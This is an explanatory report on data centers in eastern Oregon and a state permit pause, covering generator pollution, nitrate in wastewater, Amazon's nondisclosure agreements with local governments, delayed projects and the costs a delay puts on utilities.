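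Staff at the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) say routine testing of data centers' generators doesn't release a worrying amount of pollution. But Ali Mirzakhalili, the agency's air quality administrator, said that if many generators ran at once during a heat wave or wildfire, the cumulative impact would be "incredibly high". Such an event would be rare, so annual averages give little idea of the danger.

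State limits on data centers' diesel use might not hold in a regional power shortage. Oregon's permits don't let data centers switch to diesel just to relieve the grid. But the Trump administration used emergency powers five times in 2026 to let data centers elsewhere in the country do so, regardless of local pollution rules.

Local officials have largely left the matter to the state. Mark Morgan, Hermiston's assistant city manager, told Ehrlich that "we're not air quality experts" and that the city relied on state regulators. He was comfortable that the data centers could operate safely, but the state had not modeled a regional blackout, so he had no official estimate of that risk to rely on. Kotek's advisory committee added air quality to its agenda only after Ehrlich contacted the governor's office. Umatilla's city manager, Dave Stockdale, acknowledged that pollution could increase and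 is helping to plan a large battery storage facility that could replace some diesel. He said slow negotiations with state land-use regulators had stalled the project.

Generators with pollution controls emit about 90% less than standard models, but one can cost more than $1 million, almost twice as much. Amazon says all its new data centers will have them. It did not directly answer when Ehrlich asked whether it would replace its old generators.

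This limits how much the permit pause can protect air quality. Ehrlich's estimate of 38,000 trucks for Amazon's 3,700 megawatts of existing backup generators in the basin works out to about ten trucks per megawatt. At that rate, a new campus with 1,000 megawatts of standard generators would add the equivalent of 10,000 trucks in a blackout, or about 1,000 with pollution controls. A law requiring Amazon to retrofit or replace its existing generators would reduce the risk far more than stopping new campuses.

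Ehrlich's investigation began with the suspicion that steam from the cooling towers contained harmful chemicals. In *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, Ehrlich (2026) describes checking public records of the chemicals the data centers were permitted to use and finding nothing unusual for industrial cooling towers.

People who live next door face a more constant nuisance. Josh Walton's family built a house outside Umatilla when the neighbors were farmers, and it now looks out on four Amazon buildings. The lights shine into the bedrooms at night, and on most summer days the fans sound like low-flying jets. Walton said nobody told the family about the project. Officials did not have to notify them because their property, 450 feet from the site, was far enough away.

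### How much water the data centers use

Amazon withdrew 241.5 million gallons of water in Oregon in 2025, according to a company fact sheet (Amazon Web Services (2026)). Google's campus in The Dalles used more the year before, roughly 350 million gallons. Amazon's water would cover 1,000 acres to a depth of about nine inches, which is not much for an irrigated crop in such a dry region. Amazon's argument that farms use more water than its data centers is therefore sound for the region as a whole.

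Lay, however, told OPB that the industry's advocates relied on outdated data, and he asked how much more water the new AI data centers would use than the old ones (Hernandez, 2026, *As new data centers are headed to Eastern Oregon*). He counted about 20 campuses, including Amazon's, that companies had built, were building or were planning in the two counties. He said the largest project, on 1,300 acres near Boardman, would use a gigawatt of electricity. That is about a fifth of what all of Oregon's data centers use now. The project's water use would depend heavily on its cooling system.

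Amazon has promised to be "water positive" by 2030, returning more water to communities than its operations use. Even if it meets that goal statewide, one town could still have a shortage. The promise also doesn't cover the quality of the returned water, which is the bigger dispute in Morrow and Umatilla counties.

### Nitrate in the Lower Umatilla Basin

Nitrate comes mainly from fertilizer, manure and some industrial wastewater, and it seeps into groundwater. It is especially dangerous to infants in drinking water, where the federal limit is 10 milligrams per liter. Lay says thousands of people in the basin cannot drink the water in their homes because of nitrate.

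Food & Water Watch blames chemical fertilizer and industrial wastewater for starting the contamination, but says data centers have "supercharged" it. An investigation by Rolling Stone and the Food and Environment Reporting Network brought that theory to a national audience in November 2025, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United States* (2025).

The theory is that nitrate stays behind when a data center evaporates water to cool its machines. Operators reuse the remaining water repeatedly, so the nitrate becomes more concentrated. Lay compares this to boiling down sugar syrup.

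Lay's main example is PDX90, an Amazon data center in the middle of Boardman that uses city drinking water. He told Hernandez that the water going in had about 4.26 milligrams of nitrate per liter in July 2025. The water coming out in August had about 21 milligrams per liter, five times as much and twice the drinking water limit. Lay added that the samples were taken a month apart and may not have been the same water. He doesn't have such data for every data center.

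Evaporation alone could explain the increase, as a simple calculation shows for water that starts at PDX90's level.

| Share of the water that evaporates | Nitrate in the remaining water (mg per liter) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 |
| 4% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 8.5 |
| 57% | 10 (the drinking water limit) |
| 80% | 21 |

Amazon responds that it adds no nitrate to the water. That can be true even if Lay's measurements are right, because the same amount of nitrate is left in less water. The measurements are harder to reconcile with AWS's 2024 statement that up to 96% of the cooling water from its eastern Oregon data centers could go to local farmers to grow crops such as alfalfa and wheat. If 96% of the water that entered PDX90 came out again, the nitrate level would barely change. The most likely explanation is that Amazon's percentage leaves out the water that evaporates, though PDX90 may also be unusual.

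If all the water Amazon withdrew in Oregon in 2025 had the same nitrate concentration as Boardman's city supply, it would contain about 3.9 metric tons of nitrate. That is very little compared with the fertilizer that farmers spread across the 562-square-mile contaminated area. Wastewater from data centers that draw on dirtier water would contain more. On these numbers, "supercharged" looks like an exaggeration of the effect on groundwater across the basin as a whole. The effect could still be serious near particular fields, because the wastewater goes to only a few places.

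Six residents made that argument in a class action. They alleged that Amazon's data centers discharged high-nitrate water into open canals or sent it to the Port of Morrow, and that the water ended up on five farms. Amazon denied this but agreed to pay $20.5 million (McNamara, 2026, *Amazon Will Pay $20.5 Million Over Claims Data Centers Polluted Eastern Oregon*). The money would extend public water lines to homes that rely on private wells, improve water and sewage treatment, and deepen some wells to reach cleaner water in the basalt. A court has preliminarily approved the settlement and will hold a hearing on 12 January 2027.

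No court has ruled on the claims, and companies often settle to avoid a trial, so the settlement doesn't prove that Amazon polluted anyone's water. Amazon isn't the only defendant paying. Settlements in the litigation over the basin's groundwater total $51.7 million, and the residents also sued the port and several large farming operations.

Kotek's order may do little about this wastewater, because existing data centers can keep sending it to the port. The part of the order on public wastewater permits mentions cities and counties but not port districts, so it is unclear whether the port could change its permit to take more.

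Some data centers avoid the problem by evaporating all their wastewater, but Lay objects that this uses up water in a high desert. New rules on wastewater could therefore increase water use unless they also encourage operators to cool with air or treat the water.

### The campaign for a hearing in Boardman

Before the pause, Oregon Rural Action was trying to get DEQ to hold an in-person hearing on the air permit for a hyperscale data center that Amazon wants to build in Boardman. Residents sent dozens of comments asking for one, and 700 people signed a petition, according to a statement from the group reported by The Corvallis Advocate. That is a lot for a technical permit in a county of 12,000 people, although some signatures may have come from elsewhere.

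A hearing would have let residents question regulators in public about the risk of a regional blackout, which an application for one campus does not necessarily address. Residents could not have blocked the project themselves, because the decision belongs to DEQ director Leah Feldon, who can approve a project that meets the pollution limits no matter how many people object. The pause has delayed that decision and removed much of the campaign's urgency.

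Oregon Rural Action has also challenged projects at the county level. When Amazon proposed ponds at a site near the Boardman airport, Lay wrote to the planning commission that birds drawn to water they could not land on might pose a greater risk to aircraft. Amazon replied that the ponds were outside the approach corridor and that the port, which runs the airport, had not raised the issue, according to Tri-Cities Business News' *Amazon plans another data center southwest of Tri-Cities*.

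Lay also disputes that the 1,300 acres Amazon bought had no agricultural value, pointing out that almost 2,000 acres of grapes grow across the street. He says data centers now win approval so fast that he struggles to keep up, even though he follows them for a living.

Officials usually answer such complaints by pointing to the money. Morgan showed Hermiston's new city hall to Ehrlich and said, "This is paid for by Amazon." Amazon pays the city about $9.5 million a year in fees instead of property taxes on its two campuses. Lay doesn't dispute that the area needs the money, but he would prefer that Amazon pay its taxes, so that the public has some control over the spending, and contribute more toward clean drinking water.

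### Non-disclosure agreements with Amazon

On 17 November, six days after the city of Umatilla and Umatilla County filed their court petition, Oregon Rural Action released the results of public records requests. They showed that nine local governments in Umatilla and Morrow counties, including the city and Umatilla County, had signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon, OPB reported.

The agreements renew automatically every three years, and their terms apply for five years after either side ends them. A city that withdrew on the day of the announcement would have to keep Amazon's information confidential until November 2031, more than four years after the permit pause is due to end.

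The group pointed to a 2017 email in which an Amazon representative declined to give Hermiston's city manager, Byron Smith, wastewater data unless the city signed an NDA. This is the most troubling of the published records. A city may have good reasons to keep a company's construction plans confidential during negotiations, but wastewater affects everyone who shares the groundwater. If a city never receives the data, residents can't get it through a records request. Becky Davison, a Hermiston resident quoted in the group's release, said Amazon was using NDAs "to hide the answers from the public".

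Oregon Rural Action also pointed out that some of the governments defending Amazon have nondisclosure agreements with it. These agreements could make it harder to check the $1.2 billion in the governments' court petition, since the governments may not be free to name the companies involved. The agreements don't show that Amazon controls the governments, since Umatilla has clear financial reasons to oppose the pause.

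Amazon did not respond to OPB before publication. On 2 October, a week before Kotek's order, it had announced that it would stop using NDAs with government agencies on data center projects, according to WSOC TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) noted the next day that Amazon had not said whether it would release agencies from agreements they had already signed. For the nine governments in eastern Oregon, release from existing agreements matters more than the promise about future projects.

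In the same announcement, Amazon promised to publish its energy and water use every year, according to *Amazon launches new data center commitments* (Capelouto, 2026). Annual totals would help settle the argument over how much water the industry uses. To answer Davison's questions about contamination, Amazon would also have to publish wastewater test results for each site.

Some local governments are moving to restrict data center non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) without waiting for the companies or the Legislature. On 16 September, Eugene's city manager, Jenny Haruyama, banned city employees from signing them (Moore, 2026, *Eugene bans city employees from signing non-disclosure agreements for data centers*). In October, the commissioners of surrounding Lane County asked for a policy that could do the same for county staff (Blow, 2026, *County commissioners step toward a ban on data-center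 nondisclosure agreements*). Neither is one of the state's data center hubs, so they risk little with a ban. A city like Hermiston would risk more, because it depends on Amazon for millions of dollars a year.

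## Delayed projects and the utilities that would supply them

The permit pause has most clearly held up an Amazon data center at Boardman, whose draft air permit had already reached public comment. Most of the other named projects were either too far along for the pause to stop or too early in development to have lost much time. Local officials warned in October and November that they could lose investment if companies left, but they did not report having lost any.

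| Project | Last reported stage | Likely effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Boardman (probably the campus called PDX 154) | Draft air permit under review, October 2026 | On hold until July 2027 |
| Amazon "exascale" site, Boardman | Land bought, March 2026 | Depends on when Amazon applies |
| Four projects in the city of Umatilla | Two partly through permitting, two under contract, November 2026 | Up to about eight months for the most advanced |
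| Sabey, Umatilla | Steel frame going up, July 2026 | Probably none for the first building |
| Amazon, Hermiston | Two data centers under construction, September 2025 | Probably none |
| Copia Power, near Hermiston | Early steps, November 2026 | Depends on when Copia applies |
| Verrus, Salem | State canceled the land sale, July 2026 | None, since it had already lost its site |

### Amazon's two projects at Boardman

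PDX 154 is a planned campus of four buildings just east of the Boardman airport. It would have 816,000 square feet of floor space, according to Tri-Cities Business News. That would add about 5% to the data center space east of the Cascades. Morrow County's planning commission approved the campus on 31 March 2026. The plans include two ponds of 2 acres each where wastewater would evaporate. The ponds may need their own DEQ permit, which the pause would also block.

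The "exascale" project is much bigger. Amazon paid $37 million for nearly 1,300 acres near Boardman in March, and planning documents indicate that the land could hold the state's first exascale data center, according to OregonLive's *Plans call for Oregon's first ‘exascale’ data center on Amazon site* (2026). According to Hernandez, Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action expects it to use a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of electricity and told OPB radio host Dave Miller that it would take up about as much land as the city of Boardman.

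The air permit is probably for PDX 154, which already had county approval in March, when Amazon had only just bought the exascale land. According to The Corvallis Advocate, Oregon Rural Action also called the project awaiting the permit a "hyperscale" facility, while Lay uses Amazon's word "exascale" for the larger project. This isn't proof, and Oregon Rural Action said only that the pause "could" affect the project awaiting the permit.

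The campus Sabey is building in Umatilla gives a rough idea of what PDX 154 might cost. Sabey Data Centers (2025) planned 700,000 square feet there, and Commercial Property Executive's *Sabey Data Centers Picks Oregon for $950M Project* put the cost at $950 million. At the same rate per square foot, PDX 154 would cost about $1.1 billion. This estimate probably leaves out most of the computers, because companies that rent space from a developer like Sabey usually bring their own.

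DEQ opened the comment period in early September. If it needed three months to take comments and decide, as assumed above, Amazon would have had a decision in early December 2026. About eight weeks of that work remained when Kotek sent her letter. If DEQ resumes on 1 July 2027 where it left off, the decision would come in late August, or later if the agency holds the hearing that residents requested.

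Amazon was still promoting data centers in Morrow County a month into the pause. On 5 November, its representatives and county officials hosted an event in Boardman about how data centers work and how the county approves them, according to OPB's *Morrow County data center growth brings both promotion and pushback* (2026). Amazon probably wouldn't have held the event if it planned to leave soon, but the event doesn't show when the company now expects to build.

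### Umatilla's four projects and Sabey's campus

Megaw reported on 1 November that one of Umatilla's four projects was two-thirds of the way through permitting and another was halfway. If these fractions refer to DEQ's process, and that process takes nine months, including six for the draft, the first project's draft would have been ready around 1 November and would wait eight months, until 1 July. The second project's draft would be ready in mid-December and wait about six and a half months. A project under contract that applied on 1 January would have its draft on 1 July and lose no time.

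The fractions may also include city and county permits, in which case the two advanced projects could be further from the comment stage and would lose less time. Either way, only some of the four projects are likely to face a long delay. The city's estimate of its losses would be easier to judge if the city had broken it down by project.

Sabey's campus may not be one of the four, because the pause appears to have come too late to stop it. The company raised the first steel on 15 July, according to Converge Digest's *Sabey’s 120+ MW Data Center Campus Goes Vertical in Oregon*. Construction requires an air permit, so Sabey very likely has one.

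Sabey planned to finish the outside of the first building in 2026 and open a 9-megawatt data hall in 2027. A second hall of the same size would follow in 2028, and work on two more halls and a second building would begin in 2029. That building may need a new or changed permit, but not before the pause ends. Sabey executives expect construction to need hundreds of skilled workers, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*, so some of the work the unions want should continue during the pause.

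### Hermiston and the other hubs

Amazon's projects in Hermiston were also under way before the pause. DEQ took comments on the air permit for one of them, PDX194, until 22 April 2024 (Hermiston Herald, *DEQ requests comments on air quality permit for Hermiston data center*, 2024). By September 2025 the company was building two data centers in the city (Sierra, *Hermiston clears the way for data center industry*, 2025).

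That month the city council annexed 800 acres for more data centers, though no company had committed to the land. A study for the city had forecast more than 1,500 data center jobs over 20 years. A nine-month pause is less than 4% of that period, so by itself it should hardly affect the forecast. A decision by Amazon or another large company to build elsewhere would affect it far more.

Copia Power, a California company, has taken steps to build a data center on federal land near Hermiston. Kotek's state-land pause doesn't apply there, but state air pollution rules generally do, so Copia would still need a DEQ permit for a large set of diesel generators.

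The company has also proposed a 237-megawatt battery about 6 miles from Irrigon, a town of 2,000 people near Boardman. The county was still reviewing that application in early November. Batteries burn no fuel, so this project should not need the air permit that data centers are waiting for. County commissioner Gus Peterson told OPB he hoped the battery would help data centers rely less on diesel. At a meeting in Irrigon, farmer Barrett Dash opposed both more data centers and the infrastructure to support them.

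The pause holds up only projects that still need a DEQ permit, whether in Prineville, Hillsboro, The Dalles or elsewhere. The companies interested in Prineville were only considering the city in the summer, so they may lose little time.

### Projects that stopped before the pause

Several projects had already run into trouble by October, so the permit pause did not cause their problems. Verrus submitted plans to Salem before the council moved toward a moratorium, and Stapilus says the moratorium came too late to block the project. Kotek's cancellation of the land sale hurt the project more because it took away the site.

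La Pine turned away Boxminer, a Bitcoin mining company, after earlier moving toward selling it land. In the spring, Amazon proposed a data center in the orchard country south of Hood River. Officials at first seemed ready to approve it, but after protests the city council adopted its moratorium instead. Opponents in all three places had an effect without help from DEQ.

### Amazon's option in Washington

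Amazon has another large project just across the state line. In April, Tri-Cities Business News reported that the company was working to buy 500 acres from the Port of Walla Walla for a $5 billion data center project at Wallula Gap. That was six months before the permit pause, so the project can't be a response to it.

The Washington site still makes the threat to leave more believable. Amazon already owns land at Boardman, but the $37 million it paid for the exascale site is less than 1% of what it plans to spend at Wallula Gap. It could build more slowly in Oregon and faster in Washington without giving up either site. If that happened in 2027, it would be hard to prove the pause was the reason, since Amazon wanted both sites before Kotek acted.

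Companies that leave Oregon to avoid regulation may not find Washington an easy alternative, and they may face new rules elsewhere as opposition grows. In Washington, the environmental law group Earthjustice has published comments calling for an evaluation of alternatives and transparent decisions on Amazon's Attalia campus, which appears to be the Wallula Gap project. After the November elections, at least 44 ballot measures restricting data centers were on track to pass across the country, OPB reported.

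### What a late data center costs a utility

An electric utility has to prepare for a large data center years before it opens. It may have to build a substation, reserve space on transmission lines and contract for power, and it expects to recover the money through the data center's bills. If the data center opens nine months late, the utility has to wait nine more months to start billing it, but still has to pay its lenders and suppliers.

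Suppose a utility has borrowed $60 million at 6% to build a substation for a 100-megawatt data center, and has also bought the power (all figures here are invented). Over a nine-month delay, interest costs $2.7 million. The utility can resell the unused power, but if it gets $10 less per megawatt-hour than it paid, it loses another $6.6 million. The effect on other customers depends on how many there are to share the cost.

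| Cost of a nine-month delay | Per customer, with 15,000 other customers | Per customer, with 900,000 other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on the substation: $2.7 million | $180 | $3 |
| Loss on resold power: $6.6 million | $440 | $7 |

A small utility is therefore much more exposed, unless its contract makes the data center pay. The example is close to a worst case, because data centers rarely start at full power. For a 9-megawatt load, the size of Sabey's first hall, the utility would lose about $600,000 reselling the power.

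A delay can help a utility. If market prices are above what it paid for power, it profits by reselling that power. A utility that hasn't yet found enough power or finished its lines gets more time to do so. The worst outcome for a utility is to build for a customer that never arrives.

### The POWER Act and the utilities it leaves out

The POWER Act of 2025 (House Bill 3546) is Oregon's main protection against these costs. It puts data centers that can use more than 20 megawatts in a separate customer class, and the Oregon Public Utility Commission, which sets the rates of investor-owned utilities, decides what they pay. A new large data center must sign a contract for at least ten years and pay a minimum amount based on the electricity it expects to use.

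The minimum payment matters most during a delay. If it starts on a fixed date, the data center pays for the substation whether or not DEQ has issued its permit. If it starts only when the data center connects, other customers or the utility's shareholders may have to cover the cost until then. A developer might argue that its contract excuses a delay the state caused. A company that is still negotiating owes no minimum payment, so the utility would take a risk by building anything before the company signs.

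The law doesn't protect customers in the biggest hub, because it applies to investor-owned utilities and not to cooperatives or public utilities.

| Hub | Main local utility | Who owns it | Covered by the POWER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boardman and much of Umatilla County | Umatilla Electric Cooperative | Its customers | No |
| Hermiston | Hermiston Energy Services | The city | No |
| The Dalles | Northern Wasco County People's Utility District | The public | No |
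| Prineville | Pacific Power | Investors | Yes |
| Hillsboro | Portland General Electric | Investors | Yes |

Utilities that the law doesn't cover can still write similar terms into their own contracts. According to Sierra, Amazon says it pays for grid improvements. If those include everything built for its Boardman projects, a delay should cost the cooperative's other members little, but they would need to see the contracts to be sure.

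Hermiston's utility is raising its rates by 20% over three years. Mark Morgan, the assistant city manager, told Sierra that any increase in power costs from data centers would be spread across the region, because the city buys its power from the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that sells electricity from the Columbia River dams. The cost of a delay is spread across the region for the same reason.

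Morgan's argument has limits. Federal law generally keeps BPA's cheapest power from very large new customers, so local utilities often buy electricity for data centers from other suppliers. A local utility could lose money on those contracts if a data center opens late.

### Substations and power lines already under way

BPA and Umatilla Electric had committed to expanding the grid around Boardman well before the pause. Robert Echenrode, the cooperative's chief executive, called the new Longhorn Substation there "a critical investment in our energy future" in an article by BPA (2025). He said it would strengthen the regional grid as well as attract industry. Strengthening the grid doesn't depend on when Amazon gets a permit, so the substation would still have a use during a nine-month delay.

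PacifiCorp, the parent company of Pacific Power, faces a more concentrated risk. It co-owns a $1.7 billion, approximately 300-mile transmission line from Boardman to Hemingway, in Idaho. PacifiCorp plans to use its share to serve a single industrial customer, probably a data center, instead of its ordinary customers, according to Energy Central's *A 300-mile power line was supposed to serve the public*, a summary of reporting by The Oregonian.

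If that customer is an Oregon data center still waiting for a DEQ permit, the line could be ready before the data center is. PacifiCorp might then temporarily use its share of the line to serve other customers and recover some of the cost. A three-year moratorium after the pause would make the arrangement far riskier, because the customer might leave, and PacifiCorp would then lose the main reason it has given for its share.

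Amazon is taking on some of the risk itself. According to CoStar, it has made a deal for Sunstone, a planned 9,442-acre solar and storage project near Lexington in Morrow County, and is developing another data center campus in Arlington, farther west along the Columbia. Sunstone has all its required state and federal approvals and could sell power to other buyers if Amazon's data centers were delayed.

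CoStar gives Sunstone's storage capacity as 7,200 megawatts, more than all of Oregon's data centers use. The correct unit is probably megawatt-hours, and that much storage could run the exascale project for about seven hours.

These investments prepare for a lot of new demand. If PDX 154 uses as much power per square foot as Sabey's campus, it would need about 140 megawatts. With Sabey's 120 megawatts and the exascale project's 1,000, the total would be roughly 1,260 megawatts, or a quarter of what Oregon's data centers use now.

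Even without the pause, very little of that demand would have arrived before July 2027, because a data center takes a year or more to build and then fills up gradually. Most of the delay's effect on utilities will come in 2028 and later. They have time to change some of their plans, but they need to know soon whether the Legislature will extend the delay from nine months to three years.
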